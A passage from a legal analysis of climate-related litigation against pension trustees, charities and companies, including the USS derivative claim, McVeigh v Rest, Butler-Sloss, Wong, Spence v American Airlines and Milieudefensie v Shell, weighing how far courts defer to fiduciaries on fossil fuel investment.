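Three of the lawsuit's four claims concerned pensions and running costs: how the trustee had valued the scheme, whether planned benefit cuts discriminated against women, younger staff and ethnic minorities, and why operating costs had quadrupled since 2007. The fourth sought to restrain USS's investment in fossil fuels. Its holdings, which the claimants put at more than £1 billion in early 2020, included shares in Shell and Glencore. In May 2021 the trustee company had announced an ambition to reach net zero by 2050 and described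 climate change as a financial risk to its returns. McGaughey and Davies said that it had no adequate plan for that risk, and that the only rational response was to plan to sell the holdings as soon as possible.

The claimants relied partly on section 172 of the Companies Act, the duty to promote the company's success, but their more original argument used section 171, which requires directors to follow the company's constitution and to use their powers only for the purposes for which those powers were given. McGaughey (2025), one of the losing parties, explains the reasoning in *Fossil fuel divestment, directors' duties, and derivative claims*. The claimants argued that directors of a pension trustee have the power to invest so that they can provide pensions, and that wasting money on bad investments is an improper use of that power. They said fossil fuels had performed badly and would have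 little future if governments limited warming to 1.5°C, so holding them exposed the fund to a significant risk of financial detriment. They stressed that this was a financial argument, not an ethical one.

Section 171 was a clever choice but did not fit the claim well. Directors usually breach it by using a power for an improper purpose, such as issuing new shares to defeat a takeover bid. A director who buys oil shares to help pay pensions is using the power for its proper purpose, though perhaps unwisely. Unwise investment normally falls under the duty of care and skill in section 174, which the fossil fuel claim did not invoke. Invoking it would have helped little, because carelessness alone does not count as fraud under the common law test.

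As evidence that fossil fuels had performed poorly, the claimants submitted newspaper articles and a March 2021 report by Imperial College Business School and the International Energy Agency, which found that renewable power had given investors better returns than fossil fuels over ten years. During the litigation Russia invaded Ukraine, and USS sold or gave up most of its £450 million of Russian assets, including shares in companies such as the oil producer Lukoil. McGaughey presented this as further proof that oil and gas are bad investments. It is weak proof, because the losses came from the war and the sanctions that followed, and Western oil companies made record profits in the same year.

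The last part of the case concerned the members' wishes. In a survey that USS commissioned in November 2020, a large majority of respondents wanted it to stop investing in fossil fuels. USS published the results only after the claimants had released them.

### No matching loss

Leech refused permission on the papers in December 2021 and again after a hearing on 24 May 2022. The Court of Appeal dismissed the claimants' appeal on 21 July 2023. Asplin wrote the judgment, and the other two judges agreed.

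The first reason the fossil fuel claim failed was that the claimants had not shown any loss to the trustee company. If Shell's share price collapses, the fund is poorer and members' pensions may be at risk, but the company holding the shares has lost nothing of its own. McGaughey and Davies answered that a smaller fund leaves the company with less money to look after. Asplin thought they were confusing the fund with the company that runs it.

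A company set up to make neither profit nor loss can rarely meet this requirement. It could lose money if a court ordered it to compensate the fund for a breach of trust and it could not recover the money from anyone else, but by then members would already have won the direct claim.

Asplin justified the requirement by reasoning that a person who suffers when the company suffers can be trusted to act in its interests. Without that link, people could use the company's name to pursue their own grievances. This concern is legitimate, and it resembles the worry about ClientEarth's motives. But in this case the rule kept out claimants who Leech had already accepted were acting in good faith.

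The claimants might have failed even under a more generous rule, because they had not quantified any loss. According to New Law Journal, they did not say which investments USS should have sold, when, or how much better off anyone would have been. They also did not describe the plan the directors should have adopted. Mondaq reports that they showed no causal link between the fossil fuel investments and the cuts to their pension benefits.

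Those gaps are hard to avoid when most of the harm lies in the future. A claimant can argue that a portfolio is too risky before it loses money, but risk alone counts for little under a test based on loss.

### No improper benefit

The claimants also had to show deliberate or dishonest wrongdoing, or that the directors had benefited from the breach. They argued that the directors had put their own beliefs about fossil fuels ahead of members' interests and were protecting their chances of future directorships. McGaughey points out that the chair of the board had worked in the coal industry and that other directors came from banks that lend heavily to fossil fuel companies.

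Leech found no evidence for either allegation. Linklaters' *UK Court of Appeal confirms derivative action relating to climate change* reports that the appeal judges accepted that an improper benefit need not be financial, but they too found no evidence of one. A career in banking may shape a director's views on oil, but it does not show that the director gained anything by keeping oil shares in the pension fund. Asplin gave the survey little weight because only a tiny proportion of active members had completed it. Even a perfect survey would have shown only that the directors disagreed with their members, not that they were serving themselves.

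McGaughey says he did not want to make these accusations but had to under the common law. His complaint about the test is reasonable, because members who think a board has misjudged a risk must accuse it of something much worse before a court will consider their claim, and judges dislike such accusations when the evidence is weak. Asplin called it "entirely inappropriate" that the claimants had alleged fraud in the discrimination claim, according to Mondaq's *Court of Appeal rejects second major attempt at a climate-related derivative action*.

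### A challenge to investment management

Besides loss and benefit, Leech considered whether the directors had breached their duties, and he could look at the company's evidence as well as the claimants'. The company's evidence was that the directors had taken account of climate risk, adopted principles for moving towards net zero, begun a review of climate data and received training every year. They had concluded that selling the shares immediately was not in the scheme's financial interests, and preferred to keep them and use their influence as an investor.

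But Leech thought the claimants' evidence so weak that he could have thrown out the claim for lack of reasonable grounds. Pensions law required the company, as trustee, to consider the security, quality, liquidity and profitability of the portfolio as a whole, and to spread its risks. He held that the policies the claimants disliked were "well within the discretion" of the company. The Court of Appeal agreed that there was no prima facie case of breach, and Asplin called the fossil fuel claim "bound to fail". According to Climate Case Chart, she also noted that nobody had disputed that the directors had taken proper advice and were doing what they believed was best.

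Like Shell's board, the directors had acknowledged the risk, studied it and chosen a slower response than the claimants wanted. The Imperial College comparison did not show that this was indefensible. A fund that sells oil shares need not put the money into renewable power, so the oil shares should be compared with whatever the trustee would have bought instead while still spreading the fund's risks.

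Asplin's last objection was that the case challenged the trustee company's investment policy, so members should have brought it against the company itself. Derivative claims are for wrongs that would otherwise have no remedy, not for avoiding the procedural difficulties of another kind of claim. Leech had said much the same, and he also thought the declaration the claimants wanted was too vague.

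### Beneficiary derivative claims and the direct route

The Court of Appeal also discussed the *beneficiary derivative claim*, in which a beneficiary sues an outsider in their own name but on the trust's behalf, because the trustee will not. For example, trustees might refuse to sue a solicitor who gave them negligent advice. Their right to sue is trust property, so a court may let a beneficiary enforce it in special circumstances.

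A trustee company's directors are harder for pension members to sue than the company itself, because the directors owe their duties to the company. Members can enforce those duties through a "dog-leg" claim only if the company holds its right to sue the directors on trust for the members. The claim is called a dog-leg because it runs from the member to the company and then turns towards the directors.

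Judges have disagreed about whether such claims can succeed. In 1997 an English judge refused to rule one out where the trustee company ran a single trust and had no separate business or assets. A later judge rejected another because that trustee managed several trusts and had outside creditors. Asplin concluded that the argument is "not unarguable" if a company without assets of its own exists solely to run one trust. USS's trustee comes close to this, although it owns an investment management subsidiary.

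"Not unarguable" is far from established, and the other conditions are demanding too. The member has to show special circumstances. The claim must follow the court rules on representative actions, which require everyone represented to have the same interest in it. Other members may also need a say, especially if a defeat could cost the fund money. Among 476,000 members, some will want USS to sell its oil shares and others will want the highest return. A dog-leg claim may be useful when directors have stolen from a fund, because every member wants the same thing, but it looks poorly suited to an argument about investment strategy.

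Suing the trustee company directly for breach of trust is simpler. The company owes its duties to the members, so they need not show that the company lost money or that its directors gained. The main deterrent is cost, but in *McDonald v Horn* (1995) the Court of Appeal allowed pension members suing their trustees to have their costs covered by the fund. Such orders are exceptional, and a member needs a strong case to get one.

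A direct claim would have solved the standing problem but probably not changed the result. A judge would still have had to decide whether a trustee could properly adopt the investment policy, and Leech had already said that it could. A claimant would need much better evidence to expect a different answer.

### McGaughey's criticism of the ruling

In the Court of Appeal, the claimants lost on the merits as well as on procedure, as far as a court considers the merits at the permission stage. Outer Temple's *Milestone Court of Appeal judgment published in McGaughey & Davies v USSL* confirms that the judges upheld Leech's finding that there was no prima facie case of breach. McGaughey says that the court rejected the claim on procedural grounds and did not engage meaningfully with its substance. This is only partly right, though the judges did say little about the economics of fossil fuels.

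His complaint about notice is stronger for a beneficiary derivative claim than for a direct claim against the trustee company. He says the judges first asked about beneficiary derivative claims at 3.46 p.m. on the day before the hearing. Leech had already accepted that a dog-leg claim was not appropriate, so the claimants had little reason to prepare for one. But Leech had told them in May 2022 that they could sue the trustee company directly. USS (2023) quotes Asplin as surprised that they had continued after Leech warned them of the difficulties when he first considered the case on paper.

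McGaughey also says that Asplin ignored earlier rulings that contradicted her test, but some of them do not help him much. In *Industrial Development Consultants v Cooley*, the company itself sued, so nobody needed permission to sue on its behalf. In *Cook v Deeks*, the directors had taken a valuable contract for themselves, a clear case of improper benefit. *Edwards v Halliwell* concerned union members enforcing their own rights under the union's rules.

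His point about section 171 is stronger. Shareholders can use the 2006 Act to challenge directors who break their company's rules or misuse their powers, even if the directors caused no loss and made no gain, but Asplin's test prevents people in McGaughey's position from doing so. He also quotes a judge in an earlier case who wrote that courts will let someone "with a sufficient interest" represent a company for the benefit of all its stakeholders. USS's trustee company exists for the scheme members, but its only legal members are the directors they want to sue. Asplin would have to answer that trust law protects scheme members instead. That answer is adequate for a claim against the company, but it works less well for members who want to hold the directors personally responsible, because dog-leg claims are so uncertain.

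McGaughey objects that Asplin never mentioned the Imperial College report. He says that the claimants used newspaper articles to summarise evidence like this, and that Flaux, one of the appeal judges, gave a lecture before the hearing in which he wrongly described the articles as their main evidence. Short and Pugh, writing for the other side, also say that the claimants relied mainly on newspapers. Whoever is right, the report compared two classes of investment worldwide and did not identify a loss to USS's trustee company, so discussing it would not have filled the decisive gap in the claimants' case.

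His most ambitious argument is that judges must interpret directors' duties in line with the right to life and the Paris Agreement, and therefore on the assumption that governments will keep warming to 1.5°C. If they do, fossil fuels will become nearly worthless. The Court of Appeal did not address this argument. The argument has a serious weakness, because an investor has to predict what governments will do, which may differ from what they have promised. A trustee who thinks governments will miss the target may honestly and sensibly expect oil shares to keep paying dividends.

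### The reversal of the pension cuts

McGaughey describes the lawsuit as mostly successful, because USS later announced that it would reverse the benefit cuts, which he puts at about 30%. The reversal is not evidence about the fossil fuel claim, on which he admits to "limited success".

No court ordered the reversal, and the claims about pensions failed along with the one about fossil fuels. McGaughey himself mentions years of strikes and the British government's "mini-budget" of September 2022, which pushed up interest rates on government bonds. When those rates rise, a pension scheme needs less money today to pay the same pensions in future, so its finances look healthier. The lawsuit may have added to the pressure, particularly after the claimants won permission to appeal, but there were other powerful reasons for the change.

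### McVeigh v Rest: a claim about information and process

Mark McVeigh joined Rest, an Australian pension (or "superannuation") fund with almost two million members, in 2013. In July 2018 he sued its trustee in the Federal Court, alleging that Rest had not given him enough information about the climate risks to its business and its plans for dealing with them. The Corporations Act 2001 entitles fund members to the information they need to make an informed judgement about their fund, according to Climate Case Chart's *McVeigh v Retail Employees Superannuation Trust*.

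Later that year he widened the claim. He accused the trustee of breaching section 52 of the Superannuation Industry (Supervision) Act 1993 by failing to act in members' best interests and with adequate care, skill and diligence (EDO, 2020). According to Energy News Bulletin's *Rest settles over climate-related court case*, Rest had told him that climate change was one of many environmental, social and governance risks that its investment managers "might" take into account. Clifford Chance (2020) describes his case as resting on what a prudent trustee would have done. For example, he said Rest should have made sure its senior management received information about climate risk (Hall & Wilcox, *Super fund Rest settles 'groundbreaking' lawsuit over climate change risk*). The benchmark was the recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), an international body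 that set out how organisations should report climate-related risks.

McVeigh asked only for declarations that the trustee had breached its duties, and he did not allege that he had lost money. In England, the lack of an alleged loss would have ended a claim brought through a trustee company. But McVeigh sued the trustee directly over duties he said it owed him, so he did not have to show anyone else had suffered a loss.

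The parties settled on 2 November 2020, the day the trial was due to begin, so the case never reached judgment. In its published statement, Rest (2020) called climate change "a material, direct and current financial risk to the superannuation fund". It accepted that a trustee should identify the risk, quantify it where possible, take it into account when choosing investments and tell members about it. It did not admit breaking the law.

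The statement lists nine initiatives. The best known is the objective of a net zero carbon footprint for the fund by 2050. Rest also said that it would publish its holdings, report in line with the TCFD recommendations, and test its investment strategy against at least two climate scenarios. It would check how its investment managers handled climate risk and try to require them to follow the same approach. It would also consider every climate-related shareholder resolution and press companies for plans that reflected the Paris goals.

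Some of these promises, such as publishing the holdings, are easy to check. Others are so loose that it would be hard to prove Rest had broken them, because a fund can "encourage" companies or "actively consider" resolutions without changing any investments. The statement sets no interim targets for the net zero objective, so Rest could fall behind for many years without clearly missing it. None of the promises obliges Rest to sell any fossil fuel shares.

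Changes in the law also make it hard to credit the settlement with everything Rest has done since. Australia now requires superannuation funds to publish their holdings and has begun to phase in compulsory climate reporting, so Rest would have had to do some of this anyway.

### Attacking a portfolio or a process

McGaughey and Davies asked judges to find that the directors of the USS trustee had to plan to sell a whole class of assets, whereas McVeigh asked whether his trustee had properly examined a serious risk and told him what it found. A court can answer his question without deciding whether oil shares are a good investment, and a fund can give a claimant like him most of what he wants without selling anything. That made settling easier for Rest than going through a public trial.

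The contrast fits the advice Sales drew from the Shell case, to challenge how a board reached its decision instead of the decision itself. But a claim like McVeigh's might still have failed against USS. McGaughey and Davies accused the directors of overlooking relevant matters, including the Paris Agreement and the survey, but the trustee could point to its reviews and annual training. A process claim works best against a board that has done little, because a board that has commissioned studies and recorded its reasons has an answer to the claim, even if it carries on investing as before.

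### What a settlement is worth as a precedent

Because the case settled, no judge decided whether section 52 required Rest to do what McVeigh wanted, or whether he was entitled to the information. The settlement created no precedent that another court must follow. The agreement is confidential, as EDO notes, so outsiders know only what Rest chose to publish. Another member of the fund could not enforce the nine initiatives in court merely because they appeared in a press statement.

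Rest's settlement is also poor evidence of what the court would have decided. Its lawyers may have expected to lose, or they may have expected to win but thought the publicity would hurt the fund more than the promises would. McVeigh also had reason to settle, because a judge could have given him at most a declaration about past conduct. The settlement gave him commitments about the future, including a net zero objective that he had not asked the court to order.

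Rest's statement can still influence later cases because it helps establish what trustees know and regard as good practice. A large fund has said publicly that climate change is a current financial risk that trustees should measure and manage. Another Australian trustee that ignores the subject will find it harder to argue that no prudent person in its position would have thought it important. If enough funds adopt similar procedures, a judge may treat them as part of ordinary care. This effect is limited to the procedures that funds share, and the statement does not support a duty to sell.

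## Butler-Sloss, Wong and Spence: may fiduciaries choose restraint?

Shell's directors and USS's trustee won largely because judges left the decision to them. That deference should protect fiduciaries who hold back as well as those who carry on. In English charity law it does, within limits. The American pension cases are less reassuring. New York judges dismissed a challenge to fossil fuel divestment without deciding whether the policy was lawful. A Texas judge found that an airline had been disloyal to its employees' retirement plan, partly because it let climate goals influence how it ran the plan.

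### Harries v Church Commissioners

The leading English judgment is now *Butler-Sloss and ors v Charity Commission for England and Wales and anor* (Green, 2022), but it depends on the meaning of an older claim for restraint, *Harries v Church Commissioners*, which Nicholls heard in 1991. Harries, the Bishop of Oxford, sued the Commissioners, a charity that supports Church of England clergy, over its investments in South Africa. The Commissioners already refused to invest in arms, gambling, tobacco or newspapers and had a policy on South African companies, but Harries wanted a stricter policy on those companies.

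He asked for declarations that the Commissioners had to "have regard to" the object of promoting the Christian faith, and could not act in a way incompatible with it. Nicholls refused both because he thought the wording was too vague and, he said, the Commissioners' ethical policy proved that they had already had regard to their objects. Similar reasoning helped Shell's directors thirty years later.

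Nicholls then set out general principles. He did not need them to decide the case, so they did not strictly bind later judges, but the Charity Commission built its guidance on them. Trustees should normally seek the best return that is commercially prudent, because a charity with more money can do more good. Nicholls thought exceptions would be rare. One was an investment that conflicts directly with the charity's purpose, as tobacco shares would for a cancer research charity. Trustees "should not so invest", he said, even at significant cost, though he doubted the cost would be that high in practice. If an investment would merely drive away donors or make people unwilling to accept the charity's help, trustees should weigh that damage against the financial risk of selling. They could also accommodate moral objections, but only if this did not risk a significant loss.

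If Nicholls meant "must" by "should", a charity that exists to protect the environment has a legal duty to get rid of any investment that harms it, whatever the cost.

### Two charities and the Paris Agreement

The question reached the High Court because of two Sainsbury family charities, the Ashden Trust and the Mark Leonard Trust, which had about £42 million and £22 million. Their trustees had chosen to focus on protecting the environment and helping people in need. Since 2015 they had excluded fossil fuel companies from their investments, apart from single shares they kept to put pressure on the companies at shareholder meetings.

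In 2020 the trustees drew up a much stricter policy that required the whole portfolio's emissions to fit the goals of the Paris Agreement. It ruled out fossil fuel producers, tobacco and weapons, and most companies in the bottom half of the ratings for environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. The charities' fund manager estimated that this excluded about 20% of the investments open to them. The Charity Commission's barrister put the figure at more than half of listed companies, and the trustees expected it to rise as companies published more data about their emissions.

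The trustees admitted they could not say how much money this might cost. Because the decision was so important, they asked the court to approve it in advance, which would protect them from a later challenge. The Charity Commission and the Attorney General objected that approval was premature. They accepted that the trustees had carefully studied the conflict with the charities' purposes, but said the trustees had not properly weighed it against the possible loss.

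A judge hearing an application like this asks whether the trustees have the power to adopt the policy, are acting honestly, have considered what is relevant and nothing else, and have reached a decision that a reasonable body of trustees could reach. It does not matter whether the judge would have made the same decision.

Green approved the policy. It set a target return of four percentage points above inflation after fees, measured over five-year periods, which the fund manager thought achievable. Charity Commission evidence indicated that the target was in line with those of large charities such as the Wellcome Trust. The trustees would also regularly check performance against recognised benchmarks. Green accepted that the trustees could not be more precise, because markets change and companies did not yet publish all the emissions data.

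He was fairly generous to the trustees, who had a target and an optimistic fund manager but no estimate of the loss. ClientEarth did not get the same leeway when it could not show exactly what Shell should have done differently. This is because trustees who want to hold back have to show that they considered the cost sensibly, while a claimant who wants to force them to hold back has to show that no sensible person could have refused. When nobody can measure the costs and benefits well, the people who already have the power to decide will usually win.

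### A permission and not a duty

Green held that Nicholls had not laid down an absolute ban on investments that conflict with a charity's purpose, and that judges should not follow him if he had. Nicholls was thinking of simple examples in which a charity would give up very little by selling. A ban would be much harder to apply to climate change. Trustees would have to work out which of thousands of companies conflicted with their purposes, often without the necessary data, and any company they missed could put them in breach of trust.

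The Attorney General, who might have been expected to want a ban, also argued for discretion. Even the trustees' own barrister preferred that the law give trustees discretion.

Green summarised the law in ten principles. Trustees' overriding duty is to further the charity's purposes, which they normally do by earning as much as they can at an appropriate level of risk. If they reasonably think that an investment may conflict with the purposes, they may exclude it. They must weigh how likely and serious the conflict is against how likely and serious the financial effect would be. They can also consider the risk of losing donors or damaging the charity's reputation. They should be careful about decisions on purely moral grounds, because supporters may legitimately disagree. Trustees who do all this properly and arrive at a reasonable and proportionate policy have done their duty, even if a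 court or other trustees would have chosen differently.

The last principle protects a charity that sells its oil shares, and also one that considers selling but keeps them. Green declared that the trustees were "permitted to adopt" the policy and that doing so would discharge their duties. He did not declare that keeping the old policy would have been a breach, and nothing in his reasoning implies it.

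English judges have approved both choices. USS's trustee kept its fossil fuel shares so that it could influence the companies as an investor, and Leech thought this was well within its discretion. In the charities' case, the Charity Commission complained that the trustees had not considered that approach. Green rejected the complaint because the trustees had reasonably concluded that cutting emissions needed a dramatic shift in investment.

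Green still considered a direct conflict with the charity's purpose likely to be the most significant factor, and said trustees should avoid one if possible. Trustees who never thought about an obvious conflict would be failing to consider something relevant. It is also hard to see how a cancer charity could justify buying tobacco shares when it could earn the same return elsewhere, so in a case that clear there may be only one reasonable way to exercise the discretion. But the duty to avoid the shares would come from the facts of the case, not from a general rule, and it would weaken as the cost of selling rose.

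A charity's own constitution can impose a firmer duty. If the trust deed forbids an investment, the trustees cannot make it and don't need to weigh anything. Laster made a similar point about company charters in the Meta case. People who want to bind an institution to restraint do better to write that into its founding documents than to hope a judge will infer it.

*Ethical Investment by Charity Trustees*, a scholarly note on the case, argues that it matters mainly because it shows trustees have more freedom to act on ethical and other non-financial grounds than lawyers had thought. That is right, but the judgment also weakened any duty of restraint that trustees might have had under *Harries*.

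### Wong: fixed pensions and no ruling on divestment

Three of New York City's public pension funds voted in 2021 to sell their shares in listed companies that own fossil fuel reserves, and finished selling them in 2022. Wayne Wong and a few other members objected to this restraint and sued in 2023, alleging that the trustees had breached their duties by selling these investments to put more money into "green" ones.

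A trial judge dismissed the case in July 2024 because the members had no standing. They belonged to defined benefit schemes, which pay a set pension regardless of investment returns, so they would receive the same amount whether they won or lost. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Wong v. New York City Employees’ Retirement System*, they also conceded that the city's taxpayers would have to cover any shortfall.

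The members argued that nobody would then be able to challenge the trustees. The judge answered that New York's Attorney General could bring proceedings if the state's financial regulator found wrongdoing at a public pension fund. The members also tried to sue as taxpayers, but their complaint did not include that claim or allege the fraud or waste that it required.

A New York appeal court unanimously upheld the dismissal on 11 March 2025 (*Wong v New York City Empls.' Retirement Sys*, Appellate Division, First Department). The judges relied on a 2020 US Supreme Court decision that compares a defined benefit pension to a contract. They called the alleged harm speculative because the members had offered nothing to support their fear that the funds, or the city behind them, might be unable to pay. They also held that courts may not encroach on investment decisions, which belong to "politically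 accountable trustees". New York's highest court refused leave to appeal on 21 October 2025.

Brad Lander, then the city's Comptroller and chief financial officer, called the refusal "a clear and decisive victory". It ended the lawsuit but settled nothing about divestment. No court heard evidence on whether selling the shares was prudent, or even whether it cost the funds money. The comments about accountable trustees suggest that New York judges would be reluctant to interfere, but trustees of a private fund could not rely on those comments in the same way.

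The rule about injury would be the same obstacle for a member with a fixed pension who wanted the funds to sell more oil shares. McVeigh's claim against Rest might also have failed in New York if his pension had been fixed. The best way around the rule would be to show a real risk that the fund would be unable to pay.

### Spence v American Airlines: disloyal but not imprudent

Members with individual retirement accounts are in a different position, because their benefits depend on how their investments perform. American Airlines offers its employees such an account, a 401(k). Bryan Spence, one of its pilots, brought a class action in 2023 against the airline and the committee that runs the plan. Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, held a four-day trial in June 2024.

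The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) imposes two duties that mattered here. The duty of prudence requires fiduciaries to act with the care and skill of a prudent person doing the same kind of job. The duty of loyalty requires them to act solely in the interest of the plan's members, for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits and paying reasonable expenses. The US Supreme Court has said that "benefits" means financial benefits.

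American had not sold any oil shares. Mikhaylina (2025) notes in *Spence v. American Airlines* that the plan did not offer ESG funds. Spence's complaint was about BlackRock, an asset manager that ran ordinary index funds for the plan and voted the shares in them. In May 2021 BlackRock backed candidates for Exxon's board nominated by Engine No. 1, a small activist investor that wanted the oil company to explore cleaner energy. Three of them won seats, and O'Connor found that none would have won without BlackRock's votes. The case was therefore about fiduciaries who let an asset manager use their members' shares to press oil companies for restraint.

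The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2025) rejected the claim of imprudence. O'Connor judged prudence by comparing American with other fiduciaries, and the airline compared well. Its committee met every quarter and paid Aon, a leading consultant, to monitor the managers, while the airline's own investment staff checked Aon's work. Spence could not identify a fiduciary with a more rigorous process, or one running a comparable plan that had dismissed BlackRock over the Exxon vote or taken back the right to vote its shares. BlackRock had also charged lower fees than the alternatives and produced returns at least as good.

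O'Connor reached this conclusion reluctantly. He called the retirement industry "incestuous" and complained that its biggest firms set the standard judges then hold them to. His complaint has some force, whatever one thinks of ESG. If prudence means doing what everyone else does, a whole industry can be careless and no plan member can win a prudence claim against any firm in it.

Loyalty depends on motive, so the conduct of other fiduciaries was irrelevant and Spence needed no expert to prove a breach. He had to show that the fiduciaries had acted mainly for interests other than the members'. O'Connor found two such interests. One was the airline's relationship with BlackRock, which owned about 5% of its shares and held some $400 million of its debt. The other was American's own climate programme, which included a goal of net zero emissions by 2050.

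The same manager oversaw the plan's investment firms day to day and handled the airline's financial relationship with BlackRock. BlackRock was supposed to confirm every quarter that it had followed its voting guidelines, but it never sent the confirmations. The manager testified that he had received them, which was false. Another official feared that failing to satisfy BlackRock on ESG disclosure could make it harder for the airline to borrow. A former head of the committee had written approvingly about BlackRock's climate aims in an email, attaching an article called "How to Make Your 401(k) a Little Less Evil". During the period covered by the lawsuit, the committee never discussed how BlackRock was voting.

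### How far the finding of disloyalty goes

The conflict of interest is the most convincing part of the ruling, and it would be troubling even if BlackRock had no views on the climate. Someone who needs a lender's goodwill should not also supervise that lender on behalf of pension savers.

The findings about ESG are less secure. O'Connor wrote that the evidence showed ESG investing was not in a retirement plan's best financial interests, but he later held that Spence had not proved any loss. He also called climate change "unproven and nebulous", which is hard to reconcile with the financial risks that Shell's directors had identified. Victor Flatt, an environmental law professor, told ESG Dive that the ruling presents legal questions as findings of fact. American appeal judges are much slower to overturn findings of fact than conclusions of law.

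The reasoning about motive also has a gap. The emails show that some officials liked BlackRock's aims and wanted to stay on good terms with it, but they do not clearly show that this was the main reason the committee kept BlackRock and left the voting to it. The judge himself found that other large plans did the same, and many of them presumably had no loans at stake.

Spence won no money, but he won an order that imposes detailed rules on how the airline runs its plan. The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Final Judgment* (2025), issued on 30 September, permanently forbids American to allow votes or other shareholder activity on the plan's behalf that pursue non-financial ends and are not in the members' exclusive financial interest. American must appoint at least two independent members to the committee for five years. Every year the committee must certify to members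 that it and its managers pursue only financial goals, and must report any financial ties between the airline and those managers. American must publish its own and its managers' memberships of climate and ESG organisations. It may not use an asset manager that holds its fixed debt, or 3% or more of its shares, unless it keeps the people who handle that corporate relationship away from the plan.

Most of these requirements, such as appointing two people or publishing a list, are easy for a judge to check, which avoids the problem that troubled Trower in the Shell case. The ban on votes with the wrong motive is harder to check. Martin, Amert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spence v. American Airlines* that when O'Connor refused to reconsider the judgment on 10 February 2026, he allowed American to meet the certification requirement largely through paperwork. The airline can require managers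 by contract to certify their aims, and it can log the certificates and hire a consultant to review them.

He also awarded Spence's lawyers about $4.6 million of the $7.9 million in fees they had requested. That gives other lawyers a reason to bring such cases even when they cannot prove a loss. Bloomberg Government's *American Airlines Judgment Leaves Room for More ESG 401(k) Suits* (2025) had already concluded that critics of ESG can change company policy through the courts without winning damages.

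The Climate Litigation Database's *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc* lists the February 2026 ruling as the latest step and records no appeal. The ruling is one trial judge's decision, and other courts do not have to follow it. Martin and colleagues, writing in May 2026, knew of no other court that had ruled on the substance of how ERISA applies to ESG investing. The rules may become stricter anyway. The Labor Department has said it will replace a Biden-era regulation that accepted some ESG strategies, and the House has passed a bill to restrict them.

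### Whose purpose the restraint serves

Selling the same shares could be proper for the trustees of the Sainsbury charities but a breach of duty for the fiduciaries of American Airlines' retirement plan, mainly because the money serves different purposes. Protecting the environment was part of the charities' purpose, so trustees who gave up some return to avoid harming it were still serving the charity. A retirement plan exists to pay for its members' retirement, so fiduciaries who give up returns to protect the climate are spending the members' savings on somebody else's goal, however good that goal is.

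English pension law drew a similar line long before anyone sued over climate change. In *Cowan v Scargill*, which Green discusses, the National Union of Mineworkers had appointed half the trustees of the miners' pension scheme. Those trustees blocked an investment plan because it increased overseas investment and put money into energy companies that competed with coal. The judge held that the trustees had to seek the best financial return for the members, and that union policy was no reason to accept less. He left a little room for other benefits that members might want. Supreme Court judges have since approved a slightly more generous Law Commission test, under which pension trustees may act for non-financial reasons if there is no significant risk of financial harm and they have good reason to think that members would agree.

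Financial reasons give pension trustees far more freedom to divest. A trustee who sells oil shares because it expects them to lose value is serving its members, even if the sale also pleases campaigners. New York's funds defend their decision on this basis. The NYC Comptroller (2025) says they divested after an extensive review of the risk that fossil fuel reserves would become worthless and the industry would decline. Even O'Connor allowed for ESG considerations that capture a material financial risk. He objected that BlackRock had asserted a financial benefit without demonstrating it, and that American had never asked for any analysis. A fund that had documented a serious review would have a much better defense, although no court has yet tested New York's.

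A stated purpose can therefore make restraint lawful when it would otherwise look like disloyalty, so whether an AI company's board may slow down depends partly on the company's founding documents. The Texas ruling is also less of a threat to company directors than to pension fiduciaries. ERISA requires fiduciaries to act *solely* for the members, and courts judge them by their motives. Delaware's business judgment rule gives directors more latitude, and a board can usually give a business reason for caution, such as avoiding lawsuits or keeping customers' trust.

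Mixed motives are common and harder to judge. Many people who think oil shares are a bad investment also want to stop climate change. O'Connor's test depends on which motive came first, and a claimant will look for the answer in emails. Fiduciaries who hold back for sound financial reasons but talk mostly about saving the planet give future opponents evidence. The safest course is to write down the financial case before making the decision and to exclude anyone with a competing interest from the discussion.

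## Milieudefensie v Shell: outsiders sue the company instead of its directors

ClientEarth had to argue that Shell's strategy would hurt Shell, and the USS members had to argue that oil shares would hurt their pensions. People who mainly fear what climate change will do to them can instead sue the company directly under tort law, which makes people and companies liable for harm they wrongfully cause to others. They don't need to own shares or get permission to act in the company's name. Their claim doesn't depend on how the shareholders voted or whether the directors honestly believed in their plan.

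Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, sued Shell instead of its directors, and in 2021 a court ordered the company to cut its emissions. An appeal court overturned the order in 2024. By late 2026 Milieudefensie was waiting for a ruling from the Dutch Supreme Court and had started a second case.

### The unwritten standard of care

Under article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code, conduct that no statute forbids can still be unlawful if it falls short of the care society expects. Lawyers call this the unwritten standard of care. Judges work out what it requires from legislation, fundamental rights, earlier cases and expert reports. When someone has created a hazard, judges often use a checklist from the 1965 *Kelderluik* ("cellar hatch") ruling. Milieudefensie (2026) summarises the list as covering how serious, foreseeable and likely the damage is, how the person responsible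 behaved, and how burdensome precautions would be.

Shell owes its duty of care to the people it endangers, whereas directors owe theirs to the company, so those people do not have to show that the company will suffer too. The standard is also objective, so an honest belief in a sensible business case is not enough to meet it, though that belief would usually protect the directors. The cost of precautions can still be relevant.

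Dutch law also lets an association sue to protect interests that many people share. The trial court would not let Milieudefensie represent the whole world's population, but it accepted a claim on behalf of residents of the Netherlands. Shell objected that Dutch people disagree about how fast to give up fossil fuels, but the Hague Court of Appeal (2024) replied that they still have a similar interest in avoiding dangerous climate change. Although a campaigning purpose had counted against ClientEarth in London, it helped Milieudefensie, because under Dutch law an association can bring such a claim only if its articles commit it to the interests it is defending.

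### The 2021 order

Seven organisations and more than 17,000 individuals brought the original case and won an order that Shell cut the group's emissions by a net 45% from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. The Hague District Court's *Royal Dutch Shell must reduce CO2 emissions* (2021) explains that the order also covered emissions from suppliers and from customers who burn Shell's products. Shell had to achieve the cut in its own operations and make a serious effort to reduce emissions from suppliers and customers, for example by using its purchasing policy to put pressure on suppliers.

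The court intervened before Shell was in breach. It thought a breach was imminent because Shell's climate policy was vague, full of caveats and dependent on how fast the rest of society moved.

The order nearly solved a problem that later caused ClientEarth's case to fail. It set a numerical target and a deadline, so a judge could tell whether Shell had obeyed, and it left the method entirely to Shell. The judges did not have to say which oil fields to close or what to build instead, but Shell's freedom to choose became a weakness on appeal.

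### The duty that survived

On 12 November 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order and rejected all of Milieudefensie's claims, but held that Shell has a legal obligation to limit its emissions.

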